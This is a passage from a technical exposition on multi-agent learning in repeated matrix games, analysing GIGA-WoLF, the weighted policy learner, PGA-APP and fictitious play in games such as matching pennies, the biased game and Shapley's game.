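$$z_{t+1} = P(z_t + \eta_t r_t/3),$$

$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \theta)\,\hat x_{t+1} + \theta\,z_{t+1}.$$

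Here $\theta$ is the distance $z$ just moved divided by the current distance between $\hat x$ and $z$, capped at 1.

After an ordinary gradient step, the player pulls its strategy towards $z$ by at most the distance $z$ has just moved. The pull adds to the step when $z$ is earning more than $x$, because the gradient then points towards $z$, and works against the step when $x$ is earning more. In a two-action game away from the boundary, the total step is $4\eta/3$ when $x$ is losing to $z$ and $2\eta/3$ when $x$ is winning.

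The second line must start from $z_t$. Abdallah and Lesser reprint it with the acting strategy in place of $z_t$, and a program that followed their version would have no independent strategy to compare with. The pull would then always oppose the gradient step, whether the player was winning or losing.

With $\eta_t = 1/\sqrt t$, $k$ actions and payoffs of at most $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, Bowling's bound on total regret after $T$ rounds is

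$$2\sqrt T + k\,r_{\max}^2\,(2\sqrt T - 1).$$

The proof first bounds how much $x$ can lose compared with $z$. The pull never leaves $x$ further from $z$ than it was before $z$ moved, so the standard argument for gradient steps still applies. It then adds a bound on the regret of $z$, which is an ordinary GIGA player. However, Bowling uses the GIGA bound for full steps, while $z$ takes steps a third as large. Correcting this changes the total to

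$$4\sqrt T + \tfrac23\,k\,r_{\max}^2\,(2\sqrt T - 1).$$

Average regret still goes to zero. In matching pennies the corrected bound is about 0.067 per round after 10,000 rounds, twice the bound for multiplicative weights.

The convergence theorem is much narrower, covering only games with two players and two actions each, where one player uses GIGA-WoLF and the other uses GIGA. Both players must know the exact expected payoff of each action, and the step sizes must shrink so that play approaches continuous time. The strategies then converge to a Nash equilibrium. Bowling did not prove the same for two GIGA-WoLF players because the number of cases to check became impractical.

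In the difficult case, where the gradients rotate around a mixed equilibrium, the proof follows the path from one moment when the GIGA player crosses its equilibrium probability to the next. Choose units in which the GIGA-WoLF player is at distance 1 from its equilibrium probability at the start and would move along a circle at its slow speed. It moves quickly until it passes $z$ at some distance $a$, and slowly after that. If $b$ is the GIGA player's deviation at that moment and $d$ is the GIGA-WoLF player's distance at the end of the half-lap, then

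$$1 = a^2 + 2b^2, \qquad d^2 = a^2 + b^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d^2 = \frac{1 + a^2}{2}.$$

The distance shrinks whenever $z$ is closer to the equilibrium than the player was at the start. If $z$ begins outside the orbit, it drifts inwards until this happens. Bowling's published proof has $4b^2$ where it should have $2b^2$, because doubling a player's speed only doubles that term. With the correct factor, the proof guarantees that the distance shrinks to about 0.75 of its earlier value every few half-laps, instead of 0.58, and the rest of the argument still works.

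In the experiments, Bowling gave the players less information than the theorems assume. Each player saw only the rewards of its own actions and estimated the rest of the payoff vector from past rewards, as WoLF-PHC players do. The results when both (or all three) players used the same method were as follows.

| Game | GIGA | GIGA-WoLF |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | circles | converges |
| Tricky game | circles | converges |
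| Rock-paper-scissors | circles | converges |
| Blotto game, four actions against five | does not converge | converges |
| Shapley's game | does not converge | does not converge |
| Three-player matching pennies | does not converge | does not converge |

The first four results go beyond the theorem, which does not cover two GIGA-WoLF players, more than two actions or estimated payoffs. The tricky game result has some independent support, since GIGA-WoLF also converged in Abdallah and Lesser's simulations of that game with fixed learning rates. A moving reference strategy therefore seems to handle the gift better than WoLF-PHC's long-run average does, but neither Bowling nor Abdallah and Lesser explain why.

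Bowling also tested GIGA-WoLF against plain GIGA in rock-paper-scissors. The strategies spiralled towards the equilibrium more slowly and along an oddly shaped path, and the GIGA-WoLF player's average payoff stayed above the equilibrium payoff throughout the million rounds. That advantage must eventually fade, because GIGA is a no-regret method and cannot keep losing on average in a game where the equilibrium strategy guarantees zero.

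In the two games where GIGA-WoLF failed to converge, every player earned more on average than at the equilibrium, and more than any fixed action would have earned. Bowling therefore proposed a weaker goal for no-regret learners: a player's expected reward should converge unless its average regret is negative. Two players in a zero-sum game cannot both have negative regret, so the exception can apply to at most one of them. He left open whether GIGA-WoLF always meets this goal.

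## A game with lopsided probabilities and the weighted policy learner

In matching pennies and the tricky game, both players use each action half the time at equilibrium. A learner with a built-in tendency towards equal probabilities can therefore do well in both games even if it can't find other mixed equilibria. Abdallah and Lesser also studied what they call the biased game, whose equilibrium lies near a corner of the strategy square.

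| | Column: first | Column: second |
|---|---|---|
| Row: first | 1, 1.85 | 1.85, 1 |
| Row: second | 1.15, 1 | 1, 1.15 |

If $x$ and $y$ are the row and column players' probabilities of the first action, the gradients are $0.85 - y$ and $x - 0.15$. The only equilibrium is $x = 0.15$ and $y = 0.85$. The game Jacobian has eigenvalues $\pm i$, so plain gradient learners circle the equilibrium.

Abdallah and Lesser used this game to examine a weakness of their method, the weighted policy learner (WPL). Like WoLF-PHC and GIGA-WoLF, WPL varies how fast it learns, but it keeps no second strategy for comparison.

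### How the weights work

A WPL player changes the probability $\pi(a)$ of each action $a$ by

$$\Delta\pi(a) = \eta\, g(a) \times \begin{cases} 1 - \pi(a) & \text{if } g(a) \ge 0 \\ \pi(a) & \text{if } g(a) < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $g(a)$ is the payoff gradient for that action and $\eta$ is the policy learning rate. The player then takes the nearest valid strategy that gives every action at least a small probability $\varepsilon$, so that it keeps exploring.

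With two actions, let $x$ be the player's probability of using the first action, and let $g$ be that action's expected payoff minus the second's. Each update moves $x$ a fraction $\eta|g|$ of the distance to 1 if $g$ is positive, or to 0 if $g$ is negative. For example, if the column player in matching pennies chooses heads with probability 0.6, heads is worth 0.4 more than tails to the row player. With heads as the first action and $\eta = 0.01$, the row player's $x$ rises by 0.002 from $x = 0.5$, but by only 0.0004 from $x = 0.9$.

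The weights depend only on the player's own strategy and on the sign of its own gradient, so WPL, unlike WoLF-IGA, is uncoupled.

Abdallah and Lesser explain the method by noting that a mixed equilibrium lies inside the square, so a player who slows down near the edge should move towards its equilibrium probability faster than away from it. This is correct if that probability is one half, but not in general. In the biased game, a row player at $x = 0.3$ moves away from its equilibrium probability of 0.15 with weight 0.7 and back towards it with weight 0.3.

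In every two-action game, if we compare moves in the same direction, the weight is larger before the player passes its equilibrium probability than after. This is because the weight is $1 - x$ when $x$ is rising and $x$ when $x$ is falling, so it shrinks as the player keeps moving in either direction. Multiplicative weights lacks this property because it uses the weight $x(1-x)$ in both directions, and its players stay on closed loops in matching pennies.

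In a game with a lopsided equilibrium at (0.5, 0.1), Abdallah and Lesser's WPL players initially moved further from the equilibrium than plain gradient learners did, but then converged.

### From numerical solutions to a proof

Abdallah and Lesser tried to prove convergence by comparing the players' strategies at the start and end of one lap. They split the lap into four parts and derived an equation for each. They found no closed-form solution because every equation contains both probabilities and their logarithms, and the four equations have five unknowns.

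They solved the differential equations numerically instead. They placed 100 equilibria on a ten-by-ten grid and, for each equilibrium, started the players from 157 points on the edges of the square. By time 700, where one unit of time is $1/\eta$ learning steps, the players were close to the equilibrium in all 100 games. Plots like these are good evidence of convergence, but a very small orbit that never reaches the equilibrium would look the same as slow convergence.

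We can prove convergence without solving for the path by showing that some measure of distance from equilibrium always falls. In the doctoral thesis *Uma abordagem via funções de Liapunov com controle à dinâmica de aprendizado*, Macedo (2010) used the squared distance to prove convergence in matching pennies.

The following calculation, which is not taken from the literature, extends the idea to unequal stakes. Let $p$ and $q$ be the players' deviations from equilibrium, and suppose that both equilibrium probabilities are one half. If the row player's gradient is $aq$ and the column player's is $-bp$, with $a$ and $b$ positive, the WPL equations become

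$$\dot p = \frac{aq}{2} - a|q|\,p, \qquad \dot q = -\frac{bp}{2} - b|p|\,q.$$

The first term in each equation makes the players circle. The second pulls each player back towards one half, and it is stronger when the opponent is further from equilibrium. The circling terms cancel in the rate of change of $bp^2 + aq^2$, which leaves

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(bp^2 + aq^2\right) = -2ab\,|p|\,|q|\,(|p| + |q|).$$

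This is never positive. It is zero when either player is exactly at one half, but unless both are, the other player's deviation immediately moves that player away from one half. The players therefore converge to the equilibrium from every starting point.

The squared distance does not work in every other game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium, although Macedo argues that it does. It fails in one of Abdallah and Lesser's games, which has an equilibrium at (0.9, 0.9) and equal stakes, with $a = b = 0.5$. If both players' probabilities are slightly below 0.9, the row player moves away from the equilibrium with a weight of about 0.9 while the column player returns with a weight of about 0.1, so the distance grows.

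Different weights on each side of the equilibrium repair the argument. Let the equilibrium be $(x^*, y^*)$ and define

$$L = b\,c\,p^2 + a\,d\,q^2,$$

where $c$ is $y^*$ if $p$ is positive and $1 - y^*$ if it is negative, while $d$ is $1 - x^*$ if $q$ is positive and $x^*$ if it is negative. In each of the four quadrants the circling terms cancel again, and

$$\dot L = -2ab\,|p|\,|q|\,(c|p| + d|q|).$$

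$c$ and $d$ each switch value only when the term they multiply is zero, so the switches cause no jumps. With exact gradients and continuous time, WPL players therefore converge in every two-by-two game whose only equilibrium is fully mixed, including the biased game. *Stability of the Nash equilibrium under gradient ascent learning algorithms* (Bhaya, Brandolt Sodre de Macedo and Shiguemitsu Shigueoka, 2013) also gives a stability proof for WPL in two-player, two-action games, using the same general technique.

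### Why convergence is slow near the equilibrium

The damping terms are products of two deviations, so they shrink faster than the deviations as the players approach the equilibrium. The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are purely imaginary, so the linear test cannot detect the convergence.

In matching pennies, $a = b = 4$. Averaged over a lap, the distance $r$ from equilibrium follows

$$\dot r \approx -\frac{16}{3\pi}\,r^2 \approx -1.7\,r^2,$$

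so $1/r$ grows by about 1.7 per unit of time and the distance eventually falls like $1/t$. Players who start a lap at a distance of 0.1 end it at about 0.065, but players who start at 0.01 end at about 0.0095. With $\eta = 0.001$, they need about 53,000 steps to get from 0.1 to 0.01 and more than half a million to reach 0.001. WoLF-IGA players, by contrast, cut their distance by the same factor on every lap.

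Abdallah and Lesser compared WoLF-IGA and WPL numerically in a game with its equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5) and found that WoLF-IGA was only slightly closer to it after one lap. WPL's disadvantage grows with every further lap, so a comparison after one lap understates it.

The (0.9, 0.9) game is even slower. Near its equilibrium, a lap takes about 56 units of time. The players spend more than half of each lap in the quadrant where the row player's probability is below 0.9 and the column player's is above it, because both probabilities then move towards a nearby edge and their weights are only about 0.1. By the same approximation, the probabilities still vary by up to about 0.01 at time 700.

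Finite steps also leave WPL in a small orbit around the equilibrium. A plain gradient step pushes the players outwards in proportion to their distance from the equilibrium, whereas WPL's damping is proportional to the square of that distance, so the outward push is stronger close to the equilibrium. In matching pennies with exact gradients and a fixed $\eta$, the two effects balance at a distance of about $1.2\eta$. This orbit is negligible at typical step sizes, and decreasing $\eta$ over time would remove it.

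### Simulations with sampled rewards

Abdallah and Lesser's simulated players saw only their own rewards and estimated the value of each action as WoLF-PHC players do. In the two-action benchmarks, the players used the same fixed settings as in the previous section's WoLF-PHC runs, with $\eta = 0.002$, a value learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a minimum probability $\varepsilon$ of 0.1.

In matching pennies and the tricky game, one player started by choosing its first action with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.9. The WPL players' probabilities, averaged over ten runs, approached one half in both games. Runs that started at one half gave similar results. GIGA-WoLF took longer to converge, with wider swings in matching pennies.

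The coordination game in these experiments is the earlier battle of the sexes, with the same payoffs. Every WPL run ended at one of the pure equilibria. The mixed equilibrium repels WPL players just as it repels gradient learners.

WPL approached the pure equilibria more slowly than the older methods. A player who covers a fixed fraction of the remaining distance at each step never reaches them. Abdallah and Lesser reply that a player can reach a pure strategy in a single step if the payoff advantage is large enough that $\eta g$ exceeds 1. With $\eta = 0.002$, however, the advantage would have to exceed 500, and the largest in this game is 2. The minimum probability matters more in practice, since it prevents any player from using an action more than 90% of the time.

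### The biased game with a one-round memory

With a value learning rate of $\alpha = 1$, a player values each action at the reward it earned the last time it was played. Abdallah and Lesser found that WPL players in the biased game came close to the equilibrium with $\alpha = 0.01$ but settled far from it with $\alpha = 1$.

To explain this, they fixed the column player's probability of its first action at 0.7. The row player's first action is then worth

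$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 1.85 = 1.255,$$

and its second is worth $0.7 \times 1.15 + 0.3 \times 1 = 1.105$. The best reply is to use the first action every time. A player with $\alpha = 1$ never sees these averages. It compares two single rewards from different rounds, and there are four possibilities:

| Last reward from first action | Last reward from second action | Probability | Estimated difference |
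|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.49 | −0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 1.85 | 1.15 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 1.85 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

WPL multiplies the positive differences by $1 - x$ and the negative one by $x$. Divided by $\eta$, the average change in $x$ per round is

$$(0.21 \times 0.70 + 0.09 \times 0.85)(1 - x) - 0.49 \times 0.15\,x = 0.2235 - 0.297\,x.$$

The player stops drifting at $x \approx 0.75$, although its best reply is $x = 1$. At that point, upward moves are so small that the occasional downward moves cancel them. A plain gradient learner with the same noisy estimates would keep drifting towards 1, since its average estimated difference is still 0.15.

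The result generalises. If the estimated difference between the two actions has mean $m$ and mean absolute value $s$, the average movement of a WPL player is proportional to

$$\frac{m}{2} - s\left(x - \frac12\right).$$

The first term moves the player towards the action with the higher payoff, and the second pulls $x$ towards one half. With exact estimates, $s = |m|$, so the pull disappears when the two actions are equally good. With noisy estimates, the pull remains, and the player settles where $m = (2x - 1)s$. The two actions are equally good at that point only if $x = 1/2$.

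If both players of the biased game use $\alpha = 1$, this formula predicts that they settle near $x = 0.44$ and $y = 0.88$. The row player would then use its first action almost three times as often as at the equilibrium. The error in payoffs is much smaller, since neither player could gain more than about 0.04 by deviating. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the predicted resting point is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium, if the estimates are up to date.

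### Stale estimates against noisy ones

In matching pennies the pull towards one half helps, because it points at the equilibrium. With $\alpha = 1$, $s$ is 1 near the equilibrium and the eigenvalues of the average movement are $-1 \pm 2i$. Each lap therefore reduces the distance from equilibrium to about 4% of what it was, apart from random fluctuations. With noise, the approach is thus geometric instead of the slower $1/t$.

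Abdallah and Lesser emphasise the drawback of a small $\alpha$. Averaging many rewards makes the estimate precise, but the opponent changes its strategy while the player collects them. In rock-paper-scissors, both WPL and GIGA-WoLF converged with $\alpha = 0.1$, but only WPL converged with $\alpha = 1$. In Shapley's game, WPL needed $\alpha = 1$ to converge. Abdallah and Lesser attribute the failures at low $\alpha$ to players that keep moving towards an equilibrium using outdated information. The pull from noise is probably part of the reason too, since all actions are equally likely at the equilibria of both games.

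By a rough calculation, the two effects are similar in size in matching pennies. Responding to old payoffs is the reverse of extrapolating them, so it pushes the players outwards. At $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.002$, the average reward in an estimate is about 20 rounds old, or 0.04 units of time. This delay adds about 0.16 to the real part of the eigenvalues. The noise subtracts $s$, about 0.26, so the players still spiral inwards.

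If a player lowers $\alpha$, the delay grows like $1/\alpha$ while the helpful noise shrinks like $\sqrt\alpha$. The inward pull prevails near the equilibrium only if roughly

$$\eta < \frac{\alpha^{3/2}}{10}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, the policy learning rate must therefore be below about 0.0001, twenty times smaller than in the benchmark simulations. The players can have accurate estimates and still converge, but only if they learn much more slowly. In a lopsided game, they cannot speed up learning by accepting noisier estimates, because the noise moves the point where they stop.

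This also suggests why WPL performs so well in the tricky game. The gift in that game makes rewards noisier, which misleads WoLF-PHC but pulls WPL more strongly towards one half. At the benchmark settings, this pull is about 0.29, while the outward push from delay is only about 0.04. The experiment shows that WPL works in the tricky game, but it is weaker evidence that WPL would find an equilibrium elsewhere in the square.

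Abdallah and Lesser say $\alpha$ is hard to tune when the expected rewards keep changing. They were working on a version that would detect oscillations and adjust $\alpha$ automatically, and their preliminary results were promising.

### Comparisons with later learners

Zhang and Lesser compared WPL with PGA-APP, their practical version of policy prediction, and reported that PGA-APP generally converged faster. With two actions the two methods are nearly the same. Away from the edges, PGA-APP changes $x$ by

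$$\eta\left[g - \gamma|g|\left(x - \tfrac12\right)\right],$$

where $\gamma$ is the prediction length. WPL's change is

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\left[g - 2|g|\left(x - \tfrac12\right)\right],$$

which is PGA-APP with $\gamma = 2$ and half the learning rate.

Zhang and Lesser used $\gamma = 3$ in their matrix games. In matching pennies, this increases the damping relative to the circling by half. But at $x = 5/6$ the bracket is zero for every positive $g$, so a player stops there even if its first action is always better. PGA-APP with this setting therefore could not reach the equilibrium of the biased game, which requires a probability of 0.85. Zhang and Lesser accordingly assume $\gamma$ is below 1 in their guarantee of learning an optimal policy against a fixed opponent.

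The evidence from larger systems is mixed. In Abdallah and Lesser's task-allocation test, 100 agents on a grid each decided whether to carry out an incoming task or pass it to a neighbour. The average task took about 70 units of time with WPL and about 100 with GIGA-WoLF. In Zhang and Lesser's own version, agents could see the length of their queue and messages travelled faster. WPL was the slowest there, averaging 34.3, compared with 30.3 for GIGA-WoLF and 24.9 for PGA-APP. The outcome evidently depends on the set-up, and service times can't be used to tell whether the agents reached a Nash equilibrium.

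*Exponential moving average Q-learning algorithm* (Awheda and Schwartz, 2013) proposed another learner that builds its strategy from value estimates, updating the strategy as a moving average in which recent updates count most. In the paper's simulations of matrix games and games with several states, the learner converged in a wider variety of situations than earlier methods. With two actions, WPL's update is also a moving average, since the player mixes a little of the currently better pure strategy into its existing strategy. WPL differs in that the amount mixed in depends on how much better that pure strategy looks.

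*Routing Networks* (Rosenbaum, Klinger and Riemer, 2017) uses WPL to train agents that choose which parts of a neural network process each input. The algorithm listing in the main text swaps WPL's two weights, but the appendix gives them correctly. The swap reverses the sign of the damping, so in matching pennies with exact gradients, players who followed the listing would spiral away from the equilibrium.

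## Shapley's game, where most learners cycle

In 1964 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a family of three-by-three games that resemble rock-paper-scissors but make ties unattractive. This is the simplest version:

| | Column: rock | Column: paper | Column: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row: rock | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Row: paper | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row: scissors | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

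In rock-paper-scissors, a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Adding 1 to every payoff and then halving it doesn't change the players' incentives, and makes a win worth 1, a tie 1/2 and a loss 0. Shapley's game differs from this version only in that a tie is worth 0. Both games have a single equilibrium, in which each player chooses each action with probability 1/3. In Shapley's game, each player's expected payoff at this equilibrium is 1/3.

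In Shapley's family of games, a win has a higher payoff than a loss, and a loss has a higher payoff than a tie, but the exact payoffs can differ from cell to cell. The table above is the limiting case in which a loss and a tie have the same payoff. Hartline's game with a heavy penalty for ties also belongs to this family.

### Why the equilibrium repels gradient learners

Let $p$ and $q$ be the row and column players' deviations from equilibrium, each a list of three numbers that sum to zero. The expected payoff of rock is the opponent's probability of scissors, that of paper is the opponent's probability of rock, and that of scissors is the opponent's probability of paper. Gradient learners therefore move according to

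$$\dot p = Sq, \qquad \dot q = Sp, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $S$ three times returns every list to its original order, so its eigenvalues are cube roots of 1. For lists that sum to zero, they are $-1/2 \pm i\sqrt3/2$. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}(p+q) = S(p+q), \qquad \frac{d}{dt}(p-q) = -S(p-q).$$

The sum of the deviations has eigenvalues $-1/2 \pm i\sqrt3/2$ and decays to zero. The difference has eigenvalues $1/2 \pm i\sqrt3/2$, so it spirals outwards, growing 38-fold per lap of about 7.3 units of time.

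If the payoff for a tie were $\tau$ instead of 0, the real parts would be $\pm(1/2 - \tau)$. They are zero only at $\tau = 1/2, where the game is rock-paper-scissors. All the eigenvalues are then imaginary, and the learners circle as they do in matching pennies.

*On the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2022) splits a closely related version of Shapley's game into two simpler games, and the version here can be split the same way. One part is a common-interest game that gives both players 1/2 unless they tie, and the other is rock-paper-scissors with half the usual payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors, the zero-sum part, causes the rotation (the imaginary parts of the eigenvalues). The common-interest part causes the growth, because both players gain when their strategies become less alike.

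Two gradient learners with identical starting strategies have $p = q$, so they spiral into the equilibrium if their gradients are exact. A simulation with a symmetric start can therefore show misleading convergence, as in the battle of the sexes.

Forecasting could also help, but only with a long horizon. Extrapolating payoffs by a time $\gamma$ replaces $\lambda$ with $\lambda/(1-\gamma\lambda)$, which has a negative real part here if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. At $\gamma = 1$ the outward pair becomes $-1/2 \pm i\sqrt3/2$. Optimistic gradient methods extrapolate only one step ahead, so a step size of 0.001 makes their horizon 500 times too short. IGA-PP, which forecasts the opponent's strategy from the opponent's gradient, needs $\gamma$ above 1. Zhang and Lesser's theorem covers only two-by-two games with small $\gamma$.

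### Fictitious play

Shapley designed the game as a counterexample to fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951. In every round, each player calculates how often the opponent has used each action so far and chooses a best reply to those frequencies. If $\bar y_t$ is the column player's frequencies after $t$ rounds and $b_{t+1}$ is the column player's next action, the row player updates

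$$\bar y_{t+1} = \bar y_t + \frac{1}{t+1}\,(b_{t+1} - \bar y_t)$$

and replies to $\bar y_{t+1}$ in the following round. A player needs to know its own payoffs and see the opponent's actions, so the rule is uncoupled.

Except when two actions tie, a fictitious player uses a pure strategy in every round. Only the frequencies can approach a mixed equilibrium. Berger says that a game has the "fictitious play property" if the frequencies approach the set of Nash equilibria from every start. Researchers have proved it for several classes:

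- zero-sum games with two players and any number of actions (Julia Robinson, 1951)
- two-by-two games (Koichi Miyasawa, 1961), provided that players break ties in a suitable way or that the payoffs rule out troublesome ties
- games with two actions for one player and $n$ for the other (Ulrich Berger, 2005), if the payoffs are not degenerate, meaning roughly that no exact coincidences between them create extra ties
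- potential games (Dov Monderer and Shapley, 1996), in which a single function of the action profile rises by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches

Rescaling a player's payoffs or adding amounts that depend only on the opponent's action does not change best replies, so if fictitious play converges in a game, it also converges in games that differ only in those ways. But as Chen and colleagues point out, fictitious play can fail to converge in a sum of games even if it converges in each of them. For example, it converges in both parts of Shapley's game but not in Shapley's game itself.

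Convergence can also be weak where the theorems hold. Daskalakis and Pan showed that in a zero-sum game whose payoff table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, some ways of breaking ties slow convergence to a rate of $t^{-1/n}$ with $n$ actions. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold with ten actions would take ten billion times as many rounds. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) proves that in some zero-sum games with a region of equilibria, the frequencies approach the region but never settle on one point in it.

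### From converging averages to converging strategies

Swenson, Kar and Xavier, in *Strong Convergence to Mixed Equilibria in Fictitious Play*, modified the rule so that the strategies in use converge as well. In round $t$, each player independently

- plays a best reply to the opponent's frequencies with probability $1/t^r$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1/2
- otherwise draws an action at random from its own past frequencies

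The frequencies count only the rounds when a player best-replies. After 10,000 rounds with $r = 1/4$, a player still best-replies in one round in ten and has done so about 1,300 times in total. In the other nine, it acts on what it has learned. As best replies become rarer, the strategy in use approaches the player's frequencies, which still follow fictitious play, but more slowly.

The limit on $r$ keeps the players' totals of best-reply rounds close relative to their size. The players choose these rounds independently, so after $t$ rounds their totals differ by an amount of order $\sqrt t$, while the totals are of order $t^{1-r}$. The relative difference is therefore of order $t^{r-1/2}$, which goes to zero only if $r$ is below 1/2. Errors that go to zero do not stop fictitious play from converging.

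Swenson and colleagues proved that the strategies then approach the set of Nash equilibria with probability one in zero-sum games, potential games and non-degenerate two-by-$n$ games. However, the method requires each player to know which of the opponent's actions were best replies, and the actions alone don't reveal this. As with fictitious play, the method will usually lead to a pure equilibrium in the battle of the sexes, and the frequencies it relies on may never converge in Shapley's game.

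### Ever longer runs

In the version of Shapley's game above, a fictitious player chooses the action that beats the opponent's most frequent action. Suppose the row player starts with rock, the column player starts with paper, and an indifferent player repeats its last action. Play then goes as follows.

| Rounds | Row | Column | Winner | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | scissors | paper | row | 2 |
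| 4–7 | scissors | rock | column | 4 |
| 8–14 | paper | rock | row | 7 |
| 15–26 | paper | scissors | column | 12 |
| 27–45 | rock | scissors | row | 19 |
| 46–74 | rock | paper | column | 29 |
| 75–118 | scissors | paper | row | 44 |

In round 4, for example, the column player switches to rock because the row player has now used scissors twice and rock once. The row player keeps losing with scissors until the column player's count for rock overtakes its count for paper. Each switch has to outweigh a longer history than the one before, so from the fourth run on, the length of a run is

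$$T_n = T_{n-1} + T_{n-3} + 3.$$

Each run eventually lasts about 1.47 times as long as the one before it, a ratio that solves $r^3 = r^2 + 1$. A lap of six runs therefore takes almost ten times as long as the previous lap.

The averages don't converge because the runs keep getting longer. If runs stayed the same length, each would change the frequencies less than the last. Instead, the latest run always makes up about a third of all play so far, and each action's share of a player's past choices keeps swinging between about 13% and 59%. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, ran fictitious play on a version of the game that pays 2 for a win, 1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. After 100,000 rounds, the first player had used its three actions 31%, 60% and 9% of the time. After a million rounds, the shares were 39%, 6% and 55%.

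Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) explain in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* why play stays on these six pairs of actions. In fictitious play, players switch only to better replies. At a pair where one player wins, the winner has no reason to switch, and if a tie gives a lower payoff than a loss, the loser can improve only by switching to the winning action. Monderer and Sela use similar rules about switching in a short proof of Shapley's result.

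Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that the cycle attracts nearby learners, using only this pattern of better replies. The result therefore holds for any payoffs in the same order, which covers all of Shapley's family, including games with unequal equilibrium probabilities. It also covers the replicator dynamics, the continuous form of multiplicative weights. Those learners approach each of the six pairs in turn and stay longer at each one than at the last.

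When both players have only two actions, play can cycle only through all four action pairs, as in matching pennies, and this is the shortest possible cycle. The same analysis shows that in continuous time, a fictitious player's runs on this cycle have the same length on every lap, so their effect on the averages fades. Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström proved in 1998 that in a two-player game with a fully mixed equilibrium, the averages cannot converge if play follows a longer cycle.

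### Starts that seem to solve the game

Some starts do not lead to the six-pair cycle. Ganzfried drew 100,000 random pairs of initial strategies and ran fictitious play for 100,000 rounds from each. In 33,403 runs, the final frequencies were such that neither player could gain as much as 0.0001 by changing strategy. He therefore recommends trying several random starts and keeping the best result.

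The first ten starting points he lists seem to support a simple explanation for this proportion. By symmetry, the players' first best replies tie with probability 1/3. After a tie, their next replies also tie, and three tied rounds add the same amount to the total for each of a player's three actions. The differences between those totals are then the same as at the start, so the players tie forever. Chen and colleagues describe the same tied cycle for players who start with the same action.

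On that cycle, each player uses every action equally often, so the averages converge to the equilibrium. But both players earn 0 in every round, while in Ganzfried's version they would average 1 at the equilibrium, and any fixed action would also have averaged 1. Random starts are a good way to compute this equilibrium, but these runs are the worst possible outcome for players who care about their rewards.

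### Hill-climbing and no-regret learners

Most methods that converge in matching pennies fail to converge in Shapley's game. *Limitations and Extensions of the WoLF-PHC Algorithm* (Cook, 2007) proves that policy hill-climbing (PHC) diverges when both players use it. WoLF-PHC also diverged in the paper's simulations, although its variable learning rate stops it from cycling in rock-paper-scissors.

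GIGA-WoLF did not converge in Bowling's experiments either. Abdallah and Lesser found that it kept oscillating at value learning rates of both 0.1 and 1, and did worse at the higher rate.

Hart and Mas-Colell's regret-matching procedure removes swap regret, which persists in the six-pair cycle of fictitious play. In each stretch of scissors, the row player wins the first run and loses the second, which is about 1.47 times as long. By the end of the stretch, it has won about 41% of its scissors rounds and would have won 59% of them with paper. Regret-matching players react to such a difference, so they can't stay in this cycle.

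The learners still don't necessarily reach the Nash equilibrium, because an even split among the six winning pairs is a correlated equilibrium here too. Bowling notes that neither the strategies nor the expected payoffs necessarily converge under this procedure.

### Learners designed to converge here

Cook tried several modifications of WoLF-PHC, aiming to reach the equilibrium of Shapley's game without using more information. Cook reports that one of them, Partial Commitment WoLF-PHC (PCWoLF-PHC), which uses only its own rewards, "performs best" on Shapley's game and gives satisfactory results in other matrix games. This result ranks PCWoLF-PHC above the other modifications, which is much weaker than proving that it converges.

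ReDVaLeR comes with a proof but needs far more knowledge. It modifies the replicator dynamics by giving each action its own learning rate. If $\pi(a)$ is the current probability of action $a$, $\pi^*(a)$ its equilibrium probability and $v(a)$ its expected payoff, the player follows

$$\dot\pi(a) = \pi(a)\Big[\ell(a)v(a) - \sum_b \ell(b)\pi(b)v(b)\Big],$$

where $\ell(a)$ is $1 + \sigma$ if $\pi(a)$ is below $\pi^*(a)$, and $1 - \sigma$ otherwise.

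With $\sigma = 1$, only actions below their equilibrium probability receive any weight. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far $\pi$ is from $\pi^*$, then changes at the rate

$$-2\sum_{a:\,\pi(a)<\pi^*(a)} \big(\pi^*(a) - \pi(a)\big)\,v(a).$$

Adding a constant can make all payoffs positive, and this rate is then negative whatever the opponent does. The player just moves to a strategy that was known from the start.

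In *Unifying Convergence and No-regret in Multiagent Learning*, Banerjee and Peng let $\sigma$ fall over time so that the player also has no regret against arbitrary opponents. They proved that for any game with positive payoffs and a unique, fully mixed equilibrium, some schedule for $\sigma$ makes the strategies converge. Each player must know its own payoffs and equilibrium strategy and observe the others' current strategies. To choose the schedule, it also needs to know the number of players, the largest number of actions any player has, the highest payoff in the game and the lowest equilibrium payoff of any player. The method is therefore not uncoupled.

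Banerjee and Peng simulated Shapley's game with $\sigma(t) = 1/(1 + \beta\sqrt t)$, starting the players near the edges of the strategy space, where convergence is hardest. They report that the players converged. Their second test game has unequal equilibrium probabilities, but each player has one weakly dominated action. Removing those actions leaves a two-by-two game of the circling kind, so this game is a much weaker test than Shapley's.

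### Did the weighted policy learner find the equilibrium?

Abdallah and Lesser present their weighted policy learner (WPL) as the first to converge in Shapley's game without observing other players or knowing the equilibrium. They started one player at (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and the other at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), with a policy learning rate of 0.001. The probability of each action approached 1/3 when the value learning rate $\alpha$ was 1, but not when it was 0.1. Starting from equal probabilities gave similar results.

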